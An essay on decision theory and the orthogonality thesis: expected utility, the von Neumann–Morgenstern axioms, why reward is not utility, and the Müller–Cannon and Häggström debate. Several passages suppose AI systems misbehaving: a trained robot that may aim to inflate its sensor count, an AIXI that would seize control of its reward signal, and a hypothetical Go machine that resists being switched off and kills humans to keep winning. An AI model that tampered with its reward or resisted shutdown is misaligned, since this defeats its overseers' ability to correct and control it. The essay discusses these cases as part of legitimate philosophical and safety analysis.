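Suppose three agents must each choose one of three actions. Action A gives 1,000 paperclips with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing. Action B gives 500 staples with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing. Action C gives 200 meals for certain. The agents agree on the probabilities, but the first agent's utility function counts only paperclips, the second's only staples, and the third's only meals.

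For the agent that counts paperclips, the expected utility of A is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800. B and C are worth nothing to it because neither produces a paperclip. The same calculation for the other agents gives these results:

| Action | Agent that counts paperclips | Agent that counts staples | Agent that counts meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 200 |

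The agents differ only in U, and they choose A, B and C respectively. None of them has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic, and they would still disagree if they shared all their evidence.

An agent can care about more than one thing. If its utility function gives one point for a paperclip, two for a staple and five for a meal, then A is worth 800, B is worth 900 and C is worth 1,000, so the agent provides the meals. The same formula applies to this agent as to the other three.

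Numbers in different columns are not comparable, because each agent's utilities represent only its own preferences and there is no common unit. The 800 in the table therefore doesn't mean that one agent wants paperclips more than another wants meals.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

It is not obvious that a sensible agent has to multiply and add in this way, or that its preferences can be put into numbers at all. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

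Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so action A above is a lottery. A certain outcome also counts as a lottery, with a probability of 1, and a lottery can have other lotteries as its prizes. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. A person choosing between a holiday in Amsterdam and one in Bangkok may like them equally, but may not find them impossible to compare.
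- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would like an extra $10 must be willing to run some tiny risk of death for it, as people do when they cross a street to pick up a banknote.
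- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does when both are combined in the same way with the same chance of something else. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must prefer a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Under the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high.

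Some summaries leave out independence. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, gives completeness, transitivity and continuity as sufficient for an agent to behave as if it maximized expected utility. They are not sufficient, as an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows. In a draw from 100 numbered tickets, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people would rather have 33 tickets that pay $2,500 than 34 that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing.

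No utility function for money fits both choices. Set the utility of $0 at zero. In the choice with the certain prize, both options include 66 tickets that pay $2,400, and removing these shows that 0.34 × U($2,400) must be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500). The other choice requires 0.33 × U($2,500) to be greater. Someone who makes both choices can still have complete, transitive and continuous preferences. They violate only independence, the axiom that allows each outcome to contribute separately to the total. The theorem does not address whether an advanced AI would have to satisfy independence or any of the other axioms.

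### What the numbers mean

The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. If we instead assign Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4.

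These two scales represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and then adding any constant changes none of the agent's choices, so mathematicians say that U is unique up to a positive linear transformation. The agent that counts paperclips would behave the same if it counted them in dozens, or if it added seven to every score. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, and it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. Differences in utility can still be compared. On either scale, going from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large an improvement as going from Bangkok to Cardiff.

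Knowing how an agent ranks outcomes is therefore not enough to predict what it will do when it is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Suppose that staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, carrying an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

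Likewise, describing a machine as wanting "as many paperclips as possible" specifies how it ranks guaranteed outcomes, but not how it treats risk. Suppose it can have 700 paperclips for certain or a 0.8 chance of 1,000. A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips takes the gamble, because 0.8 × 1,000 is 800, which is more than 700. A machine whose utility is the square root of that number takes the 700, because √700 is about 26.5 and 0.8 × √1,000 is about 25.3. Yet both always prefer more paperclips to fewer. Yudkowsky's definition of the paperclip maximizer avoids this ambiguity by making value proportional to the number of paperclips over time.

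The four axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what the preferences are for. For example, they rule out preferring paperclips to staples, staples to meals, and meals to paperclips. But a machine that maximizes the expected number of paperclips satisfies all four axioms, and so does one that minimizes it.

### Where the thesis enters

Expected-utility theory builds in the thesis most obviously through the utility function, U, which has to come from outside the theory. The formula for expected utility works equally well for any U. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, notes that people often interpret the theory as an account of taking the right means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental and value rationality, and describe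 expected-utility theory as a theory of only the first. They regard this as a serious gap, because people can use the theory to work out how to act on their preferences, but not to answer questions such as how much an animal's life matters.

The formula also gives actions no value of their own, since U applies to outcomes and an action gets its expected utility entirely from the outcomes it might lead to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares utility and expected utility to two data types in a programming language that cannot be converted into each other. His example is a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck. A cynic says that she really acted for the sake of the importance she attached to her decision. According to Yudkowsky, the cynic has confused the high expected utility of her action with the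 outcome she wanted, which was for her son to be alive.

The basic formula contains no instrumental goals because it links actions directly to final outcomes. They appear only when one fills in the steps between. If a certain situation usually leads to a good outcome however it comes about, an agent can save effort by aiming for that situation first. Someone who wants chocolate needs to get into the car to drive to the shop, but won't tear off the car door with a steam shovel to get in. On this account, an instrumental goal is a planning shortcut that a competent agent drops when it stops being useful.

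Finally, evidence changes P but not U. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent that becomes certain of a fact gives any other claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the fact was true. There is no corresponding rule for revising utilities. Suppose the agent that counts paperclips has a fourth option, D, which gives 400 paperclips for certain. It prefers A, which is worth 800. Then it learns that the machine needed for A is faulty and will work only 30% of the time. A is now worth 300, so the agent switches to D, though it still values paperclips exactly as before.

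For the same reason, such a machine could read all of moral philosophy without becoming any less interested in paperclips. It would learn much about what people think is good and how they are likely to act, and all of that would go into P. The theory allows a real agent's utilities to change, as people's tastes and values often do, sometimes after reading a book. But it treats such a change as something that happens to the agent, not as a step in the agent's reasoning.

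The philosopher David Lewis tried to use expected-utility theory to refute Hume's opponents, who hold that a belief about what is good can move someone to act without any separate desire. Lewis formulated their view as a necessary link between how much an agent desires something and how strongly the agent believes that it is good. He claimed to prove that an agent with this link would become incoherent as it learned new things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several philosophers have replied, some by formulating the anti-Humean view in ways that escape the proof and others by arguing that the proof relies on a false assumption. It would therefore be unsafe to rest the instrumentality thesis on Lewis's argument.

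### What the mathematics leaves open

U can represent any preferences that satisfy the axioms, not just preferences about the number of objects. The description of an outcome can include how it came about. An honest agent can give a lower utility to every outcome in which it has lied, and can distinguish its own lies from other people's. An agent might care only about paperclips it made itself, or might value a meal less if someone stole the ingredients. It could also prefer a history in which things get better to one in which they get worse, even if both end in the same state. So the claim that actions have value only through their outcomes is weaker than it looks, because an "outcome" can include the action.

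Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit into expected-utility theory. Suppose an agent refuses to kill an innocent person whatever is at stake. The theory would have to represent the agent as ranking every outcome with such a killing below every outcome without one. But nearly everything people do carries some tiny chance of killing someone, so an agent with this ranking would let that chance override almost every other consideration. The ranking also conflicts with the continuity axiom. Defenders of such prohibitions may reply that a moral theory needs a separate account of risk.

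People who hold the substantive view, that some final goals are contrary to reason, can also use the theory by adding limits on which utility functions a rational agent may have. For example, they could accept the formula and all four axioms and add that a rational agent gives some weight to the wellbeing of others. The agent that counts only paperclips would then be irrational, even if all its calculations were correct. The philosopher John Broome goes further and interprets utility as a measure of how good outcomes are. On his reading, "meals have more utility than paperclips" means that meals are better, whatever anyone wants.

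Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe how one can move gradually from one view to the other. Many who think that rational people maximize expected utility would first remove desires that rest on false beliefs, such as a wish to drink from a glass that secretly contains petrol. One could then remove desires that are objectionable in themselves, even when the person knows all the facts. The agent would still maximize whatever was left, but this second step abandons Hume's framework because it requires a standard for judging ends that doesn't come from the agent's own desires. Maximizing is therefore compatible with both views, and the disagreement is over what may go into U.

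A deeper problem is that the axioms may not rule out any choices without a theory of ends. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c seems to violate transitivity, but they can reply that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes, so their preferences are not circular. If people may always divide outcomes this finely, no pattern of choices violates the axioms. Similarly, anyone who makes both of Allais's choices can say that winning nothing after giving up a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than ordinarily winning nothing.

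Thoma describes several proposals for limiting this. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other, which requires a judgment about which preferences are rational. If he is right, even the requirement of consistency depends on a small amount of substantive rationality. Philip Pettit would instead ask whether the outcomes differ in some quality the agent cares about, and James Dreier would ask whether the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. An instrumentalist can accept either of these last two proposals, but they are more permissive, and an agent with strange enough concerns could avoid most charges of inconsistency.

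The theorem also runs in the opposite direction from the formula. Someone using the formula to make a decision starts with U and works out what to do, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started with the agent's preferences and derived U. Many decision theorists conclude that utilities are only a convenient summary of preferences, not something in the agent's mind that causes its choices. On this reading, we have no separate record of the agent's ends to check its preferences against. Broome's hotel guest wants to live but sits singing while the building burns. If we infer his preferences from what he does, he prefers singing to survival and may be perfectly consistent. We can say that he is failing to take the means to his end only if we know that end in some other way.

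### From decision theory to AI

In their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) begin with the idea that a rational agent does the right thing, which they take, as a first approximation, to be whatever will make the agent most successful. They call the standard for success a performance measure. In the wording of *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, course notes that closely follow the textbook, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximize its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designers built in.

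The performance measure plays the role of U, but it begins in the mind of a designer or user, since machines start with no desires of their own. Some agents contain an explicit version of the measure. In others it is only implicit, and the agent may do the right thing without representing why it is right. For example, a simple robot vacuum cleaner might turn left whenever it hits a wall. Its makers judge it by how clean the floor is, but nothing inside it represents a clean floor.

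The standard model that Stuart Russell rejects is a more general form of this approach. He sums it up in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". In this model, a machine counts as more intelligent the better its choices are likely to serve those objectives. A route planner, for example, takes a destination and a cost for each road and finds the route with the lowest total cost. Russell finds the same pattern outside AI, where control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize expected losses, and economists maximize welfare or profit.

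Besides arguing that objectives are hard to state precisely, he objects that the standard model takes a definition of intelligence that is reasonable for humans and applies it to machines, even though only humans are entitled to pursue their own objectives.

Russell's alternative, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, still fits the expected-utility formula. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to its owner wanting only paperclips and a 40% chance to the owner wanting only staples, and that a paperclip would matter as much to the first kind of owner as a staple would to the second. If it has to choose now between the earlier actions A and B, A has an expected value of 0.6 × 800 = 480 and B has an expected value of 0.4 × 450 = 180. It makes paperclips, just as it would if its fixed goal were a weighted mixture of the two. But if it can ask the owner first, it will choose A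 if the owner wants paperclips and B if the owner wants staples, for an expected value of 480 + 180 = 660, which is 180 more than if it chose now. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty about the objective makes no practical difference if the machine can never learn more, but does if further evidence might arrive. That evidence still changes only P, because the machine's fixed final goal is to satisfy the owner's preferences and it is learning what they are.

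The most abstract version of the standard model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, not a program that anyone could run. At each step AIXI acts, and it receives an observation and a number called a reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. It then follows the policy π, a complete plan for how to respond to whatever happens, that maximizes

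Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

In this formula, q is one of those programs, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward the policy would collect between now and some fixed future time if q correctly described the world. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which ones will produce an output.

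AIXI has the same structure as the original formula. The weights on programs take the place of P, and AIXI discards programs as its observations rule them out. Total reward takes the place of U, and no observation can change what AIXI maximizes. Naudé quotes Hutter as saying that all tasks requiring intelligence "can naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility". This claim is about how tasks can be described. A system can perform such a task well without containing a utility function, as the vacuum cleaner does.

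### Reward is not automatically utility

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. Designers choose a reward function, which gives a number at each step, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The textbook aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Because this aim also involves maximizing an expected value, the reward function can look like the machine's utility function, and Naudé lists reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions in AI.

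Designers usually make the reward depend only on the current state of the environment and perhaps the latest action, whereas a utility function can apply to a whole history. Suppose someone wants a factory to make paperclips and staples on alternate days. If the description of the current state doesn't record what the factory made yesterday, no such reward function can express this preference, but a utility function over histories can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this kind of limitation as a reason to doubt that reward functions can represent what people want. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by adding the relevant history to the state.

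A more important difference is that the reward function is part of the training process rather than part of the trained machine. In a typical setup, the machine tries various actions, a separate program computes the rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's internal settings to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The trained machine is the result of these adjustments, and it can often keep working after the designers switch off the reward program.

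Suppose engineers train a robot arm to make paperclips. A sensor above a red bin counts each paperclip that falls in, and the training program gives one point of reward per count. After long training, the robot fills the bin quickly. It might be choosing actions to increase the number of paperclips. It might instead be aiming to get paperclips into red bins, or to get the sensor to register high numbers. Or it might have many habits that work well in that room but don't amount to any single goal. All four kinds of robot would earn the same reward during training, so the engineers can't tell from the scores which kind they have. The four kinds would behave differently from one another if someone painted the bin blue, or if the arm could reach the sensor.

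Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do something unintended in new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people typically describe this problem as a mismatch between the utility function the system learned and the one humans intended. People who describe it this way assume that the system learned *some* utility function. The robot with a collection of habits did not learn one, and might not have learned one even if its reward had perfectly matched human wishes.

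If training found a policy that was optimal in every situation, the machine would at least behave as if it valued total discounted reward. But actual training covers a limited range of situations and finds only approximately good policies for them. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that expected-utility theory can give a full analysis of systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, which combines this kind of training with large neural networks.

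Chatbots add a further step between what people want and what the system learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from that model. The people comparing answers usually judge something narrow, such as which response follows the instructions better. The reward model therefore estimates judgments about one kind of task, not anyone's preferences about the world as a whole.

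AIXI is different because Hutter defined it to choose its actions for the sake of reward. An AIXI rewarded for every paperclip would make them only as long as that was the best way to get reward. If it found a way to control the reward signal, it would have no reason to continue. A paperclip maximizer in Yudkowsky's sense has the paperclips themselves as its goal. Rewarding a machine for each paperclip, even with perfect accuracy, is therefore not enough to make it a paperclip maximizer.

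## Can a highly intelligent agent have any final goal?

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. A highly intelligent agent could therefore want to cure diseases or to make paperclips.

Many people seem to assume that a highly intelligent agent could not have just any final goal. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken belief that AI systems will become more moral as they become more intelligent. If that belief were correct, a machine intelligent enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would also be too moral to do it.

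### The exceptions

The thesis is qualified with "more or less any" because it has exceptions. Bostrom points out that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated set of goals. An agent's goals also have to be connected to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, a file about paperclips that the rest of the program never reads is not a goal. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

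Armstrong writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals are incompatible with certain levels of intelligence because they refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of reasoning that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. An agent might want to prove a statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove, so becoming that version would prevent it from achieving its goal. Armstrong also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material, or that looking them up would take the agent twenty years each time.

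Armstrong then defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is reasonably simple and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He needs to argue only about highly intelligent agents because any agent can be made less intelligent. The goal of maximizing the number of paperclips meets both conditions.

The thesis also allows for designs that cannot have certain goals. It requires only that, for each goal, at least one possible agent has it. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of a version of AIXI, the idealized agent that maximizes reward. Its goals can concern only what reaches its sensors, so nobody could easily adapt it to have a goal about diamonds out in the world.

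### Possible, buildable, no harder, likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strengths:

- Possible: there is no contradiction in the idea of a highly intelligent agent that wants only paperclips.
- Buildable: such an agent could exist in our universe, with limited computing power, and someone could make it.
- No harder: wanting paperclips makes it no more difficult for an agent to be intelligent than wanting something else would.
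- Likely: people will in fact build highly intelligent agents with goals like this.

The paperclip maximizer mainly supports the claim that such agents are possible, because we can describe one in detail without running into a contradiction. But being able to imagine something is limited evidence that it is possible. For example, it is easy to imagine a flat map of countries that needs five colours to keep neighbours from sharing one, but mathematicians have proved that no such map exists. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about laws of nature. We know of no law that ties intelligence to particular goals, but many physical laws would have looked improbable to anyone speculating about them long before their discovery.

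Because we can imagine a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, anyone who says such an agent is impossible has to explain why. But being able to imagine it isn't enough to establish the thesis, and is almost no evidence that such an agent is likely, because a superintelligence that wants only to plant oak trees is just as easy to imagine.

Yudkowsky defends what he calls the strong form of the thesis, that it is no harder for an agent to be intelligent if its goal is to make paperclips. If powerful aliens offered to pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to grow food in the meantime. If people can work out the best plan for making paperclips when they are paid to, an agent that simply wants paperclips can work it out too. Some goals are impossible even for people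 who are well paid to pursue them, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky says that an agent with a given goal need be no more limited than an agent paid to pursue it.

He also says he would be wrong if an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake needed a mental defect to stop it from noticing how pointless they are, and if that defect made it less intelligent. The aliens' employees would not need such a defect, since they know exactly why they are making paperclips.

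This strong form is about how hard it is for the agent to think well, whereas Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to create than human-like ones is about how hard it is for engineers to give the agent a goal. If he is right, intelligent machines are more likely to have some goals than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this would be a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals, though not a reassuring one.

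The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion because some people take it to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, learning how intelligent an agent is would tell us nothing about what it wants. In the essay's poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These polls are tiny and the wording clearly mattered, but they suggest that even people who know the term disagree about what it means.

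The difference matters because only a small fraction of conceivable goals are compatible with human survival. If AI systems got their goals at random, disaster would be almost certain. But engineers don't choose goals at random, and neither Bostrom nor Armstrong gives an argument that the outcome would be the same as if they did. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reads the thesis more carefully, as the claim that skill in means-ends reasoning does not *guarantee* that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this reading, the thesis removes one reason for confidence that AI systems will have safe goals, but it doesn't predict which goals they will have.

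### From ideal planners to real ones

Bostrom's main argument is that intelligence, as he uses the word, is largely the ability to search for good plans, and that the same search can serve any goal. For example, a planner that can work out how to get steel to a hospital can also work out how to get it to a paperclip factory.

Armstrong adds that if an AI contains an explicit utility function, the thesis is trivially true, because a programmer could replace that function with another. But human brains and neural networks have no such replaceable part, so he looks for an argument that covers them too.

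Armstrong starts with ideal agents. AIXI will pursue whatever reward its designers set up, and they can attach reward to any goal they can measure. This nearly gives a maximally intelligent agent for each goal, though strictly speaking AIXI maximizes the reward, not the paperclips that the reward is supposed to track. Armstrong's other example avoids this problem by imagining an unlimited computer outside the universe that predicts the results of every possible action and advises an obedient agent inside the universe on how to achieve its goal.

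Neither agent could exist in practice, so Armstrong imagines giving an ideal agent the task of designing a machine that *could* exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeded, that machine would be an intelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible must accept three claims that Armstrong finds extraordinarily strong: that even a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail, that a determined human society would fail after a million years of trying, and that no course of training or evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal.

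Armstrong acknowledges that all the other failures follow from the single claim that no efficient real-world agent with that goal can exist. Listing them shows how much the sceptic is committed to, but someone with a good argument for that claim could accept the whole list.

Armstrong's arguments about machines that people could build are more concrete. Human goals already range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and what people do as a means to other ends varies even more. People walk dogs, solve equations and fill in forms because someone pays them. He suggests building the employer and the employee into one machine. One part would measure progress towards a target and reward the other part, which would do the work. The machine as a whole would pursue whatever target the first part measured.

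Armstrong considers the view that every superintelligent machine humans could design would end up with one of a few goals. This would have to hold even if the designers knew about the effect and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be "before it started feeding the hungry". Armstrong concedes that his arguments are weaker against the more modest view that some large categories of goals are out of reach. That view would still refute the thesis, but it would affect the paperclip maximizer only if maximizing paperclips fell into one of those categories.

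Perhaps Armstrong's most persuasive argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent machine whose goal was to make paperclips, and that machine could ask the Oracle which of its options would produce the most. Together they would be a superintelligence with a paperclip goal. An opponent of the thesis would have to say that nobody can build an accurate Oracle, or that it would refuse to answer when the questioner had a bad goal. Armstrong presents his arguments as evidence, not proof, that people could build an agent with any goal they liked.

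### Future Tuesdays and the limits of "intelligence"

If Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, an agent could learn every moral truth there is and still want only paperclips. Many philosophers think he was wrong. Bostrom gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis might survive even so:

- The agent might have a standing desire for paperclips that is strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produce.
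- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it.
- Its mind might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how these interact would not apply.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that each of these reasons is only something one *could* believe. That is fair, but Bostrom needs only these possibilities here to show that refuting Hume would not be enough to refute the thesis. The point about overriding desires is hard to dismiss because it allows that moral beliefs can motivate and requires only that desires sometimes override them. An opponent would have to show that moral beliefs always override conflicting desires in a sufficiently intelligent agent.

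Bostrom uses Parfit's case of indifference to future Tuesdays to separate intelligence from full rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

If Parfit is right, this preference makes the man less than fully rational, but he could still be intelligent. He could be excellent at arranging painful operations for Tuesdays, and could allow for the risk that a delay might push one to Wednesday. A paperclip maximizer could likewise plan well even if its final goal is irrational.

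Bostrom also argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them, a machine might still plan superbly while lacking a faculty it needed to fully understand them.

This reply makes the thesis harder to refute, since Bostrom can attribute any moral insight to a faculty other than intelligence. But the thesis could still be false, because planning well across the whole range of human affairs may require that other faculty.

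### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's narrow definition causes trouble when he and others go on to warn of disaster. They set out the usual argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
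3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, like that of humans but much greater, while in the premise about goals it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal.

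They then try to use one meaning of intelligence throughout. If it means general intelligence, the premise about goals is doubtful, because humans can reflect on and revise their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the premise about control is doubtful. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it evaluates nothing beyond the board.

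A Go machine would have to consider the world beyond the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that realizes it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. People who worry about such machines believe it could think of these things but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to winning would stop before asking whether winning is worthwhile.

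The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go machine takes its off switch into account because the switch affects whether it wins. In doing so, it considers more means to winning without needing a new end.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether its goal was a good one, since people can. But being able to consider a proposition doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe so. It could also consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility, everything else being equal". If utility means games of Go won, an intelligent machine will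 not believe this, because it is false. Häggström also expects the machine to judge any proposed new goal by the goal it already has, so it would rarely switch.

Häggström's reply seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, because a machine that can think about goals need not tend to adopt better ones. But the reply works only if "better" means "better by the machine's present standard". If there is also an objective standard, the machine might recognize that some things matter more than Go by that standard, and the question is then whether this would affect what it does. Häggström is aware of this problem. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not realize that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is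 somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

Müller and Cannon do not deny that a machine could have great instrumental intelligence and a foolish goal. They say it could cause very significant damage, but they object to the inference from the possibility of such a machine to the extinction of humanity.

### Would it care about moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence should be better than people at discovering which things are good, and it might discover that paperclips are not worth pursuing. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues cautiously that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then act on them whether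 or not its designers wanted it to.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone is not enough. It must also be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths and will act on them once it knows them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", which he doubts but does not rule out.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that sincerely judging an action to be right involves being motivated to do it, and about 45% rejected it. Dung adds that realists are probably more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer people hold both views than these figures might suggest.

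Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect anyone. He considers people who have an excellent theoretical grasp of morality but are completely unmoved by it, such as a professor who writes first-rate papers on ethics and gives others good advice. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they say he is not making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because he uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

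This answers internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgment. A realist could instead make the causal claim that understanding why suffering is bad tends to change what the thinker wants. If this happened in every possible intelligent mind, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be impossible. If it only tended to happen, as the "decent chance" in *Against Coercion* suggests, such a machine would be possible but less likely. Either way, the realist would need evidence about minds that did not evolve as ours did, and little exists.

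Objective morality might also turn out to be bad for humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered what a superintelligence would do if the true morality required maximizing pleasure. It would have reason to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way.

### Can values and intelligence come apart?

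Dung says that a successful attack on the thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He discusses one argument that comes close, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, highly intelligent systems would tend to have moral abilities too. Dung answers that a system with moral *abilities* might still not care about morality. Railton also allows that someone could build a superintelligence without morality, so his argument is only about what is likely.

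In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values evolved together in living things, because both serve survival, and that they can't be separated without serious damage. A bitter taste, for instance, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Values of this kind help an animal pick out what deserves its attention.

Heylighen argues that without such guidance, an intelligent agent would be overwhelmed by possibilities. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. A paperclip maximizer that tried to list every possible obstacle would have to include rust, termites, lightning and nesting birds, then work out a response to each, and it would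 never finish. Heylighen concludes that separating intelligence from values is "highly unrealistic". Even if a company built a machine obsessed with one goal, he thinks it would be far too ineffective to exterminate humanity.

He is right that an intelligent agent needs some way of ignoring most possibilities. But it could do this for the sake of a single goal. Chess programs play very well without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because they estimate which positions are promising, and these estimates matter only as a means to winning. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about curiosity. A paperclip maximizer doesn't need to value science for its own sake if it can see that research now will mean more paperclips later. It also wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles. It would only have to deal with the important ones better than its opponents, as a human general does.

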